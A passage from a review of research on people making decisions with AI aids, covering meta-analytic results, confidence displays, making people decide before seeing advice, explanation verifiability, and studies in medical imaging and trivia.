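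The results are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people working alone. But the combination did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

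People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, in which the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
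| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be correct on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. Participants achieved most of what was possible on birds, but on hotel reviews they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

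Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features. That may go too far, because the experiments with explanations also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Explanations could also have helped on some tasks and done harm on others, so that the effects cancelled out. The result is still good evidence against assuming that an explanation will help.

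In over 95% of the AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did best. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to tell whether dividing the work helped. The MASAI trial also divided the work, using the AI's risk score to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram.

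Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person, such as a doctor, may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall.

### Showing the model's confidence

An obvious remedy for users who trust an aid too much on some cases and too little on others is to show them its confidence in each prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online participants, who predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. In each of 40 trials, participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to submit it or the AI's. Half saw how often the AI was right about similar people.

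Participants who saw this figure chose the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%. The others chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. The figure therefore helped people calibrate their trust to the AI's reliability, but it didn't make their final predictions more accurate.

The reason is that when participants and the AI disagreed, the AI was right more often. Alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Suppose that in 100 cases with two possible answers, the AI is right 55 times and a participant 50 times. If they disagree on 45 cases, one of them is right each time, so the AI must be right on 25 and the participant on 20. Overruling the AI every time would therefore give the participant five fewer right answers than following it, even though the AI is barely better than a coin toss.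 Distrusting the AI when its confidence is low helps only if the user is more accurate than the AI on those cases. When the AI's confidence was high, extra trust should have helped, but participants rarely disagreed with it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested explaining each prediction with a bar chart of how much each fact contributed to it. The chart improved neither trust calibration nor accuracy, but only nine people saw it, far too few to rule out a useful effect.

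When Rezaeian and colleagues added confidence probabilities to an AI's diagnosis of breast ultrasound images, clinicians' accuracy barely changed. A radiologist might gain more from seeing the AI's confidence if she has information that the model lacks, such as the patient's earlier scans, because she would then be less likely to make the same errors as the model.

Confidence figures can also fail to help users decide what to do when they disagree with an AI. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 1,440 decisions by teams of experienced trivia players working with language models. Each team answered first, then saw two AI answers with confidence figures and explanations. When players and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance.

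### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

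In one version, participants chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the advice. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and in a third, they had to click a button to see it. These designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately, but participants still followed wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who like demanding mental work benefited more than others.

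*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that these designs also reduced reliance on correct suggestions, which can cancel out the benefit if the aid is usually right.

There is only weak evidence that judging a medical image before seeing the advice helps. The order made little difference to biased decisions in the Milan mammography experiment or to final accuracy in the skin-disease experiment by Xu and colleagues.

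Experts can also abandon a right answer after committing to it. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose rare syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces. The geneticists diagnosed each child, then saw a network's prediction and could change their answer. One group also saw a heat map and scores for the importance of the eyes, nose and mouth. The network classified 12 photographs correctly and 6 incorrectly. The table shows how the geneticists' accuracy changed, in percentage points, and how their confidence changed, on a scale from −2 to 2.

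| Change after seeing the prediction | Prediction only (18 people) | With explanation (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, network right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Accuracy, network wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Confidence, network right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, network wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

On the six photographs the network got wrong, geneticists in both groups ended up with about 1.3 fewer right answers than they started with. They might have done worse if they had seen the prediction first, but the experiment didn't test that. The explanation didn't improve accuracy. It seems to have made their confidence match the network's correctness slightly more closely, although with so few people this could be chance.

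A review can also lose important findings when it summarises a study. The 2026 review appears to include this experiment, since it describes a facial phenotyping tool tested on 31 clinical geneticists. It reports high satisfaction with the explanations, whereas Sümer and colleagues found that the geneticists welcomed the predictions but were sceptical of the explanations.

Other researchers have made clinicians compare alternatives instead of making them answer first. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports only two positive results on resistance to wrong advice, both from designs of this kind. One design showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and the calibration of their trust. These results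 are promising, but the two studies had only 26 participants in total.

### Making an explanation cheaper to check than the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend. A user can do the task herself, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, accepting the answer is tempting. For example, when an AI answers a question about a text, checking its explanation may require reading the text anyway.

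In five experiments, a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, but not when it was easy. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. In a separate experiment, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a right answer earned them more money.

This account implies that a more accurate aid needs explanations that are quicker to check. Suppose that avoiding an error is worth ten minutes of a reader's time and that checking always reveals the error. Each check is then worth up to two minutes if the aid is wrong in one case out of five, but only six seconds if it is wrong in one out of a hundred. A missed cancer harms the patient far more than the loss of ten minutes would, but the radiologist does the work of every check and may never hear about the cancer she missed.

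Medical imaging provides only indirect evidence for the idea. Searching a chest X-ray for a faint nodule takes much more effort than looking where an arrow points, and radiologists given explained advice raised fewer false alarms than those given unexplained advice. A direct test would keep the images and the advice the same and vary only how easily doctors can check the explanation, as the maze experiments did.

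### Learning where the model fails

Users who know which kinds of cases an aid gets wrong can focus their effort on those. General warnings can teach them this, and a warning about altered photographs slightly helped lay people calibrate their trust in a skin-lesion classifier. Users can also learn by seeing their own results and the aid's.

Such feedback doesn't always teach people which cases to doubt. All 72 participants in the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues had 20 practice trials and learned after every trial whether they and the AI had been right. Those who didn't see confidence figures still chose the AI's prediction about as often when it was close to a guess as when it was almost certain. Sixty trials may be too few for people to work out which combinations of age, job and education lead a model to make mistakes.

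Experienced trivia players seem to have learned more. Over successive rounds of the tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, the teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18%. The rounds had different themes and there was no comparison group, so easier questions may have contributed. Players could also stop an AI teammate from answering certain questions on its own. Doing this raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but 73% of these decisions came later than they should have, sometimes after the AI had lost points for the team.

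An aid can also show, with each case, how accurate it has been on cases of that type. Some participants in the hotel-review and bird experiments saw this information. The accuracy figures for the two tasks don't isolate its effect, but participants judging hotel reviews still did worse than the AI, which makes it doubtful that the information is enough by itself.

This remedy is largely untested on medical images. None of the 51 studies in the 2026 review examined whether clinicians' trust becomes better calibrated over time. Feedback is also harder to provide in a hospital than in a quiz. A trivia player learns the answer within seconds, but a radiologist may not learn that she and the classifier were wrong until an interval cancer is diagnosed two years later, and she may never be told.

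### Does an explanation have to make the answer verifiable?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a simple theory of why explanations so often disappoint. It argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reasoned is not enough. Fok and Weld also think that for most tasks, no explanation makes verification easy.

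The theory is most convincing when the aim is to outperform the AI. A user who only agrees with the AI more often can match its accuracy but never exceed it. To exceed it, she must be able to tell wrong advice from right. That ability may come from her own knowledge instead of the explanation, as it probably did for the people who classified birds.

The theory is too strong if the aim is only to do better than people alone. Lay people judging skin lesions could hardly verify GPT-4V's written explanations, but the explanations still raised their overall accuracy because the classifier was usually right.

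The experiment by Kayser and colleagues raises another difficulty for the theory. Text combined with a heat map helped doctors when the quality of the explanations matched the correctness of the advice, although neither explanation could prove a diagnosis. The doctors may have noticed when the two contradicted each other. The theory fits this result if verification includes any clue that an answer might be wrong, but then it is hard to imagine a useful explanation that wouldn't fit. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to decide in advance which explanations people can check. The maze experiments came close to this, and their results support the theory.

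The geneticists' results partly support it too. Highlighting a child's eyes doesn't let anyone confirm a syndrome, and accuracy didn't improve. But if the explanation did reduce confidence in wrong diagnoses, it could still be useful, because a geneticist who doubts a diagnosis can order a genetic test, which is better evidence than the image.

Fok and Weld also distinguish outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the AI was right in the particular case, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether following it was sensible given what the user knew. Suppose a family doctor judges 70% of moles correctly and follows a classifier that judges 95% correctly. When she follows it on a mole it gets wrong, she has over-relied by outcome, but her strategy was sound if she had no way to recognise the error. Over-reliance is usually counted by outcome, so users can be blamed for errors that nobody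 in their position could have caught.

How much verification is possible depends on what the AI claims. A radiologist can look for a nodule the AI has marked, but can't use today's mammogram to verify a prediction that a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. Researchers can, however, compare many past predictions with what happened to the patients, which is the kind of verification Afroogh and colleagues propose.
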